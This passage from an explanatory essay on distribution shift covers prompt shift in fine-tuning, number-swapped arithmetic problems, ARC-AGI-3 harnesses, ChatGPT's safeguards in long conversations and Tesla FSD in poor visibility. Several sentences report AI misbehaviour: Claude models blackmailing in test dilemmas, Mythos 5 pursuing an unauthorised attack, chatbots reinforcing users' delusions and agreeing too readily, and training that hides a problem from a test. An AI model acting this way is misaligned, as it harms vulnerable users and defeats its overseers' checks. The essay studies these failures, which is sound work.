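An analyst can calculate σ and ν from data; σ is large when the model's representation of a text predicts its loss poorly, and ν is large when a few examples carry most of the weight. C_Y and C_D represent how much the missing variables would improve predictions of the loss and of the weights, and ρ represents how strongly those improvements correlate. The analyst cannot calculate these three without the missing variables, and so has to choose plausible values by comparison with variables in the data. The method also assumes that every kind of text in Q had some chance of occurring in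 P, so it does not cover the wholly new inputs in Zhao's proof.

Most experimenters avoid needing to know what internet text a model was trained on by controlling a later stage of its training, changing a known problem so that its exact text is new, or writing new tasks after training has ended.

### Prompts from other months, users and places

Developers usually pretrain a chat model on general text, then train it further, or fine-tune it, on users' requests, called prompts, paired with good answers. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, kept the pretrained model fixed and changed only the fine-tuning prompts. In their framework, LENS, P is therefore a known set of prompts, and Q is a set that arrives later or comes from other people.

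The prompts come from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million queries. People got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers use what they typed. Each record includes a time and an approximate location. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and answer of each English conversation, removed duplicates, and built 192 combinations of training and test data from the remaining pairs, which numbered about 479,000.

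| Split | Model's training prompts | Test prompts | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Everything up to some earlier month | A later month | 64 |
| User group | One of eight groups, based on when users first appeared and how much they wrote | Another group | 56 |
| Place | One of nine regions, such as Tokyo or California | Another region | 72 |

The splits use 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open-weight models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set, producing 81 models. They trained each one to imitate the answers in WildChat, which larger OpenAI models had written.

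Each model was then compared with an "oracle" fine-tuned from the same pretrained base on the same amount of data. The oracle's data came from the same user group or region as the test prompts, or from all months up to and including the test month, but excluded the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts in each setting, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the better answer or declared a tie.

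The table shows how the models without the shifted training data did against their oracles. MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 that compares two collections of text through the language model's own numerical representations, with higher values for more similar collections. Two random samples of WildChat score 0.96. (The published rates add up to slightly less than 100%.)

| Split | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
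|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

On average, the models lost 73% of these contests. The paper's abstract calls this a "73% average loss", which is easy to misread as a 73% fall in quality. The loss rate would be 100% if a judge always gave the oracle's answers 8 out of 10 and the other model's 7.9.

LENS compares a model fine-tuned on the original prompts with its oracle, which is fine-tuned on the new prompts, and tests both on the new prompts. The figure therefore measures how much training on the new prompts would have helped. It is not a robustness gap either, because a robustness gap compares one model's performance on the new prompts with its performance on the original ones. A model could lose most of its contests with the oracle without answering the new prompts any worse than the original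 ones.

For shifts over time, the two sides were nearly level, at 44% to 37%. They also shared much of their training data, because an oracle for month 7 trains on earlier months too. Losses and the measured shift both grew with the delay between training and testing.

The results for user groups and places are strikingly lopsided, given that the models share a base, a teacher and a quantity of data. The measured shift cannot explain them, because the user groups differ less by MAUVE than the months do. Repeated templates may be part of the explanation. Heavy users often reuse one long instruction with a new message pasted in, and Seegmiller and Preum found several copies of one such template when they read 90 pairs of prompts by hand. Removing exact duplicates leaves these variants in place, so an oracle may have been trained on near-copies of its test prompts. That would give it a real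 advantage with those users, but it would also make the results weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that the ability to follow instructions does not transfer to new groups of people.

The verdicts also depend on GPT-4o. Seegmiller and Preum instructed it to ignore the length and order of the answers, but they acknowledge that language models have known limitations as judges.

These results don't show how a frontier model responds to new users. The 14-billion-weight model did no better against its oracle than the 7-billion-weight model from the same family, but we can infer little about much larger models from doubling the size of a small one. The fine-tuning sets were also tiny, with 10,000 prompts for each month or user group and 5,000 for each region. The closest real case is a company that fine-tunes a small open model on its own customers' messages and then opens in another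 country. It could compute MAUVE on incoming prompts without labelling any answers and treat a falling score as a sign to collect new training data, but the model's answers would not improve until someone retrained it.

### The same sums with other numbers

Arithmetic allows a more controlled test, because a researcher can change a problem and calculate the new answer exactly. In one well-known school problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so she sells 48 + 48/2 = 72 altogether. If she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, the same method gives 30 + 30/5 = 36. A model that has learned the method should solve both versions, but one that has partly memorised the public problem may fail the changed one.

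Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated this kind of change. A language model turns the problem into a formula, and a program checks that the original numbers give the original answer. The language model then proposes new numbers within limits that keep the story sensible, such as a whole number of friends, and lists the exact words to replace. The program makes the replacements and computes the new answer from the formula. The researchers allowed no calculator, and they kept the numbers small because language models already had a reputation for making mistakes with large ones.

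In tests of three open-weight models, accuracy fell below the original level only on GSM8K, a set of varied school problems that take two to eight steps. The tests also used MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter and more regular problems.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
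| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figures are larger, with drops of 25.8 points for Gemma4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS. Barker and colleagues changed only problems that GPT-OSS had originally solved, and measured each model's drop from 100%. That starting point is right for GPT-OSS but too high for the other two. GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of the 2,000 GSM8K problems and Gemma4 solved 1,627, so Gemma4 solved at most 86% of the problems GPT-OSS solved. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 solved at most 88%.

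The selection also explains why all three models seem to improve on MAWPS with new numbers. Dropping the problems that GPT-OSS got wrong removed many that were also hard for the other two. The selection was much stricter on GSM8K, where the pipeline and a final audit rejected most of the changed problems, leaving 732.

The 12-point drop for GPT-OSS is the cleanest estimate, but it is probably too high. A model that answers with some randomness would fail a few of the problems it had solved before, even if it retried them unchanged. Some of the new questions may contain errors that the automatic checks missed, and cut-off or unreadable answers may have counted as wrong. That leaves moderate evidence that new numbers cause some errors in longer problems, and good evidence that they hardly matter in short ones.

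A calculator would prevent arithmetic errors, though the model would still have to choose the right calculation. Frontier models are far stronger at mathematics than the three in this study, so the size of the drop does not apply to them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. But the same model scored 7.8% on a set of small puzzle games.

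### Games without instructions

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds benchmarks on which people do well and AI systems do badly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March. Each game is a small, turn-based, two-dimensional world with no stated rules or goal. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. The designers assume only basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can block one another. They wrote the games from scratch and keep most of the official test games private, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them.

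The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. A model that needs many more actions than this median scores lower. People can solve every game, but an individual often does not. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

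When the interactive reasoning benchmark launched, every frontier model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Within eight months, the best score on the standard test was 79%.

| Model | 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
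| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for Fable 5.2 are from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra is in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Astra's 100% score is on ARC Prize's *Results* page.

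The setup stays broadly the same down the standard column while the models change, so most of the rise reflects better models. It may not all come from a better grasp of unfamiliar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The article compares the result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This resembles the case of CLIP and sketches, where training data that covered a style made new pictures in that style easier for the model.

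The comparison concerns one model from July, and scores since then are much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics in a compact notation of its own and used it to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive and said the key unknown is how robust this modelling ability is. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

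### What the adapted setup supplied

A language model plays through a harness, a program that sends it each new frame of the game as text and passes its chosen action back. The two setups differ in how much of its own past the harness lets the model see.

OpenAI described the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models write private reasoning before they act, but the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

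OpenAI's engineers kept the private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced deletion with compaction, which condenses a long history into a shorter one. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same weights, then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize at first defended its neutral harness as the fair way to compare companies. From September, ARC Prize published scores from both this standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The adapter adds the two features that OpenAI had described, but no hints about the games or tools for writing code.

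Adaptation raised GPT-6 Astra's score at the maximum reasoning setting from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000. The best adapted score, 99.9%, came at a lower setting. The adapted run still scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", so keeping the model's earlier work mattered more than adding reasoning at each step.

Other harnesses supply more than memory. The PRO-LONG harness let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra built separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for running AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% inside its harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. The two scores are directly comparable only if both runs used the same games.

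### Scaffolds and governance layers on an unfamiliar task

These harnesses are wrappers, since they do not change the model's weights, and they turned mediocre play on unfamiliar games into nearly perfect play. Wrappers can therefore help a model with unfamiliar inputs. The near-perfect score also limits how large the system's robustness gap can be. If we treat lost points as errors, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter has an error of about 0.1% on Q. Its error on familiar games cannot be less than zero, so its gap cannot exceed about 0.1%.

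R_Q(f) has not changed, because f still gives the same response to the same input, but how much this shows depends on what we count as the input. For a model playing a game, the input is the whole record that the harness sends, including any earlier reasoning. OpenAI trains its models with that reasoning in place and runs them that way in its own products, so removing it from the record adds a second shift to that of the unfamiliar game. The adapter removes this second shift, but the game remains just as unfamiliar.

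A scaffold changes the input before the model answers, so the system returns f(s(x)), where s is the change, and the model computes a new answer from better material. A governance layer acts after the model has answered and returns w(x, f(x)). Suppose a model answers 627 of 1,000 questions correctly. A flawless filter could block all 373 wrong answers, which might be extremely valuable, but it could not get another correct answer from the model. Giving the same model its missing notes might raise the 627 to 900, but the remaining 100 errors would reach the user without warning, because this kind of scaffold does not check anything.

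Some products do both jobs. If a layer blocks an agent's action and returns the reason, the agent has new information and may do better on its next attempt. An engineer could find out how much each job contributes by running the layer once with these explanations and once without them.

A scaffold is also limited under distribution shift because it can only bring out ability that is already in the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had retained reasoning and compaction, but Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones. Astra's lead is unlikely to be due to easier games, since Sol's standard score was lower on the semi-private set than on the public one.

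A scaffold can itself work on some inputs and fail on others. Researchers at Duke designed one early harness using a small set of public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Retaining the model's reasoning is a more general approach because it includes nothing specific to one game, but it helps only when the model's earlier thoughts are worth keeping.

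The setup can change which model looks better. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 9 points on the standard harness but trails it by about 2 with the adapters. A buyer therefore needs the score for the setup that the product will use. OpenAI advises developers to use its newer programming interface with both settings on. If a developer connected GPT-6 Astra to a product through software that discards its reasoning, the product would use the same weights that scored 99.9%, but its setup would be closer to the one that scored 62.7%.

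## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games much better when it could see a longer record of its own reasoning, but in ordinary conversation a long record can make a model less reliable. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in mental distress worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules.

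The statement followed cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. By October 2026, at least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. A California court is handling a number of cases together, as OpenAI noted in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The reports alone do not establish that the chatbot caused any particular harm.

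### Why a long conversation is unfamiliar

A language model has no memory of a conversation apart from the text it receives. With every new message, the surrounding program sends the earlier ones again, so the model's input at turn t is the whole record:

x_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, …, u_t)

Here the u's are the user's messages and the a's are the model's earlier answers. Developers train safe behaviour by showing the model example records with good replies, or by scoring the replies it produces. If most of the examples end after a message or two, P contains many inputs like x_1 and x_2 and almost none like x_300. The input containing the 300th message is then out-of-distribution, even if the message itself uses familiar words. Good behaviour may still carry over from short records to long ones, but the short examples cannot guarantee it, and developers can include only a tiny sample of the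 possible long conversations.

Unlike a photograph classifier, the model produces part of this shift itself. If a_5 agrees too readily with a user's mistaken belief, the next input contains that agreement. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text consistently with what came before, so a_6 may agree too. Q therefore depends on f, and a small fault can lead a conversation further and further from the training data.

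The user's earlier messages can also change the right answer. A request that is harmless on its own may be alarming after something the user wrote an hour earlier. If we look only at the last message, this is a concept shift, because the same words need a different reply. The full conversation includes the earlier message, but the model has to connect it with the request. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots on every platform it tested missed clear signs of a mental-health crisis, often because they followed a side issue or a medical explanation instead.

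Length adds risk even without any shift. Suppose a model gives a bad answer with probability ε at every turn, and the errors are independent. Over T turns,

probability of at least one bad answer = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε, the chance of failure at each turn, is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over ten turns and 63% over a hundred. Long conversations would therefore go wrong more often even if the model had no robustness gap. A gap exists only if ε is higher at later turns, which is the problem OpenAI described.

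### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how language models perform when the same task arrives over several messages instead of one. They used six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. They split each complete instruction into pieces, and a simulated user, played by another language model, revealed at most one piece per turn. In one mathematics problem, for instance, the user might first ask how many clips Natalia sold altogether, then say that she sold 48 in April, and only later add that she sold half as many in May.

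The experiment used more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 open and closed models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model did worse when the instruction came in pieces. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 39%, but a figure caption gives 35%.

The researchers ran each task many times, so they could separate the drop in performance into two parts. They defined a model's aptitude as its score on a good run, at the 90th percentile, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could still do most of the tasks, but success on a given attempt depended much more on luck. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then build on that solution even when later messages contradicted it.

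When the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop. The conversations were also short by the standards of a heavy ChatGPT user, so the drop comes from spreading information over turns rather than from length. The study did not test safeguards, but it supports part of the mechanism behind OpenAI's statement, which is that a model's own early answers can mislead it later.

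*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than to unreliability. It reports a method that reduces the drop considerably across several models. Both accounts hold that most of the ability is still there, so a scaffold might recover it. Laban and Hayashi tried a simple one that restated all the pieces in a last message. It recovered some of the loss for two OpenAI models, but not all of it, because the conversation still contained the models' earlier wrong answers.

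Later researchers have worked on both the model and the layers around it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of how a conversation's history affects later answers, cites one method that resets the conversation when the model becomes uncertain and another that retrains the model with rewards for accuracy and for abstaining. All 15 models in the original experiment date from mid-2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect game play over many turns suggests that the drop would be much smaller today, although messages from a game are more orderly than messages from a person.

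### The layers OpenAI added

By August 2025, ChatGPT had classifiers that blocked some answers, and OpenAI had introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The reminders were meant to make long conversations rarer, and so keep more users in the conditions where the model works well, but they didn't change the model's answers. Microsoft had taken a more forceful approach in 2023, when it temporarily capped the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot. A cap prevents anyone from reaching the 300th message, but the chatbot can't answer anything past the limit, and the cap may cut off a person in the middle of asking for help.

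The next layer was routing, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, the system may switch from the default model to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such cases. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that routing happens message by message and that the switch is temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

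The router is a gate, and the second model is its fallback. The second model receives the same long conversation, including any bad answers from the first, so it may share some of the first model's weakness.

Parental controls followed later that month. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours of use and receive alerts in a limited range of high-risk situations. In May 2026 OpenAI added a similar option for adults, described in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk of self-harm*. The user names a trusted person, and if the system detects a serious risk, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to alert that person, ideally within an hour. Alerts can help even when the model's answer is poor, because they bring in someone from outside the conversation, but they still depend on the system detecting the risk.

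OpenAI also began to estimate users' ages. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) set out the company's plan to send anyone identified as under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT. Age prediction addresses a shift in who uses ChatGPT, regardless of how long their conversations are.

The newest layer is a scaffold that OpenAI introduced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It uses safety summaries, which are short factual notes about worrying signs in a user's earlier conversations. A model trained for this task writes the notes. The system keeps them for a limited time and gives them to ChatGPT only when they are relevant to a serious concern. Without such a note, no model could take account of a sign from last week's chat, because it would not be in this week's record.

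### What the published figures measure

The main change to the model itself came on 3 October 2025, when OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. More than 170 clinicians contributed; some wrote ideal replies and others rated the model's. Later that month, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported three kinds of results. Automated graders scored the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic, clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, and OpenAI estimated how often replies to real users did not fully follow its rules.

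| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Resulting fall in failures on the automated test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Fall in failures in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

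The automated scores compare two models on the same test, so they measure the effect of retraining. The clinicians' ratings also compare models, but the baseline is an older model. OpenAI attributes the figure for self-harm in real use to both the new model and additional safeguards. It credits the model update for the figures on the other two topics, but by then it was also routing some sensitive conversations to safer models, and the post gives no separate figure for routing.

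The three measures roughly agree on self-harm, but on the other topics the automated test shows a far larger gain than the clinicians found. The clinicians compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, but that probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had reported that the August version gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies, so comparing with the older model should have increased the gain the clinicians found. Some of the difference may be noise, since the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

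The design of the automated tests probably contributed too. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Like ImageNet-A, such tests tend to make the next model look better than it is. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to good and bad behaviour to train the model and to track its progress.

To test long conversations, OpenAI assembled a new set of hard cases based on real situations and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. Many of its other tests also used long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. The new model has to recover from those replies, which makes this a demanding test of the weakness Laban and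 Hayashi found.

GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, lost some of these gains. It did slightly worse than the October model on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than the August one. Early measurements in real use, with wide margins of error, pointed to a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance. A developer who retrains a model for other reasons, such as to make its tone more conversational, has to check again whether the safeguards still work.

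In May 2026 OpenAI reported further gains. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Safety summaries carry information between conversations, so these gains presumably come mainly from retraining. In tests that ran across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These gains reflect the combined effect of the summaries, which are a scaffold, and of training the model to use them.

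OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because ChatGPT receives any mistake in a summary as though it were fact. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

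By September the company was separating the two kinds of change more clearly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI runs its difficult safety tests on the model without system-level safeguards. For conversations whose danger is clear only from the broader context, OpenAI also ran the tests with safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. GPT-6 Astra made significant gains on all of these tests. Comparing results with and without the safeguard shows how much of a system's safety comes from the model, which a single figure for real use cannot show.

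In the latest figures, from October 2026, Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation in ten responses would fall from 78% to about 10%. Errors probably cluster, because a bad reply stays in the conversation and can influence later ones, so fewer conversations would contain a violation but some would contain several. The improvement is large whether measured per response or per conversation. The simulated cases are much harder than ordinary use, so the 1% failure rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails real users.

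### Tests by outside researchers

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published a much broader comparison in August 2026. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 variants of models from several companies, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that the lab had defined with clinicians. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%, but they still sometimes struggled in less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing that might reflect the user's own situation.

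OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave the lab special access to compare their consumer apps with their APIs, the interfaces that let software developers use a model with fewer of the product's layers. Apart from showing banners that pointed to sources of help, the apps were not generally safer than the APIs. This suggests that most of the progress in what the chatbots write came from better models. The comparison provides little evidence about layers such as parental alerts, which are meant to work outside the conversation.

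*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit from April 2026, found large differences between ChatGPT's app and the API. This does not necessarily conflict with Transluce's finding, because an app can differ from an API in many ways without being safer overall. The audit also found that behaviour at one API endpoint changed within two months, so the date of a test can matter as much as whether it uses the app or the API. Within the app, GPT-5 encouraged delusions less than GPT-4o did, but still to a substantial degree.

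OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It has no separate model, only layers of prompts, settings, classifiers and interface features. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compares results from before and after the launch on more than 4,000 prompts. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and takes some funding from AI companies. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to make a referral to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should.

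Age prediction failed in a simpler way. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen settings during many days of testing, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The model had the stated age, but the layer that chooses the settings did not act on it.

Testers explicitly raised serious risks on more than a dozen new accounts without triggering a parental alert, while accounts with weeks of sensitive history did trigger alerts. OpenAI was originally concerned that the model became less reliable as a conversation grew, whereas the alert system seems to need a long history before it works. The model and the alerts could complement each other for a long-standing user, but a teenager who writes about a crisis on the first day of a new account would have to rely on the model alone.

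The comparison isolates the layer's effect less well than an experiment that switched the layer on and off. OpenAI updates ChatGPT often, and a change to the underlying model between the two rounds could have made the results better or worse. The failures of alerts and age prediction are better evidence about the layer, because the layer itself performs those functions.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on clinician-led tests of six models by the company Mpathic. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder and licensed psychologist, said the quality of advice tended to degrade in extended conversations, but she gave no figure for the decline. The tests also found that the models handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs. In September, OpenAI released an open set of test conversations to make comparing models easier. *Introducing MentalHealthBench*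 (2026) describes the set, which covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies.

### Which training carries over

Retraining seems to have produced most of the improvement, so it matters whether its effects extend beyond the kinds of conversation that developers thought to include. In *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this question for alignment training, which aims to make a model act on its developer's intended values. They tested older Claude models as agents in fictional dilemmas, where a model could respond with harmful behaviour such as blackmail.

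The obvious remedy, training on cases closely resembling the test, substantially reduced bad behaviour on the test but did not improve results on separate automated audits, which the researchers had kept out of training. Anthropic's technical report calls this kind of training risky because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there.

Other training material was much less like the test but generalised better. In one set of conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on these conversations reduced Claude's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test required Claude to act rather than advise. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Examples of good behaviour alone were often not enough. The best results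 came from teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or from training it on richer descriptions of its overall character.

An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also connected with Anthropic, suggests why explanations might matter. They trained models first on documents discussing a specification of the intended behaviour, then on examples of that behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values in new situations, depending on which specification their documents described. Examples alone are consistent with several rules, as the pictures of stars and moons were, and the documents helped determine which rule the model learned.

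Given these results, the jump from 27% to 92% in OpenAI's October 2025 figures may partly reflect training close to the test, since the company used the same guides to train and test the model. Newer models also improved in Transluce's evaluation, the closest thing to a separate audit, so the gains are not confined to OpenAI's own tests. But Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users realistic, and both evaluations deal with crises that developers now expect. Anthropic's experiments involved agents facing dilemmas, so they do not show whether teaching reasons also keeps a model steady over 300 messages.

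Like the older Claude models in those experiments, the newer Mythos 5 behaved harmfully. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an examination of why the model had pursued an attack that nobody had authorised.

Developers can check for narrow training by holding back one kind of case from training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Automated attackers wrote the test prompts, half of which came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A developer could run a similar test for length by training a model on sensitive conversations of up to 50 messages, then comparing its failure rate per reply at message 50 and message 500. If the rate stayed the same, the developer would have direct evidence that the training carried over to conversations ten times as long.

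## Tesla's camera-based driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. It steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At motorway speed, there are only a few seconds to get the driver involved, whereas OpenAI's reviewers aim to decide within an hour whether to alert someone when ChatGPT's safeguards detect a serious risk. Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD customers in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

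A neural network, the model f, plans the car's path from camera images. The degradation detection system is a detector that should recognise when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver, who is the fallback and then takes over. Unlike the expert who labelled flagged photographs in the earlier example, the driver has to supervise all the time, so an attentive driver may brake even if the system gives no warning.

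Older Teslas used radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch to cameras alone, and it sent out the degradation detection system as a software update.

Glare, fog and dust are common on the road, so they are not obviously out-of-distribution, and Tesla has not published how much of its training video shows them. Training on more foggy video could help if the model fails because fog is unfamiliar, but it cannot recover information the camera did not capture, such as the position of a car hidden by the fog.

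### What the regulator found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone.

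On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA's 2026 notice of the same title covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for review. It also describes the problem more narrowly than in 2024, when the concern was that the car's engineering controls failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. The 2026 concern was that the degradation detection system failed to detect the problem and warn the driver. The alleged fault is therefore in the layer around the driving network, although the network's own errors are also involved.

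In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where the system again missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It is unclear from the notice whether this last finding applies to all nine of the listed crashes.

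The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under federal rules on 27 June 2024 and began developing an updated detector the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Even in those three, an earlier warning would have helped only if the driver had responded in time. NHTSA says its concerns cover the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", but in March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

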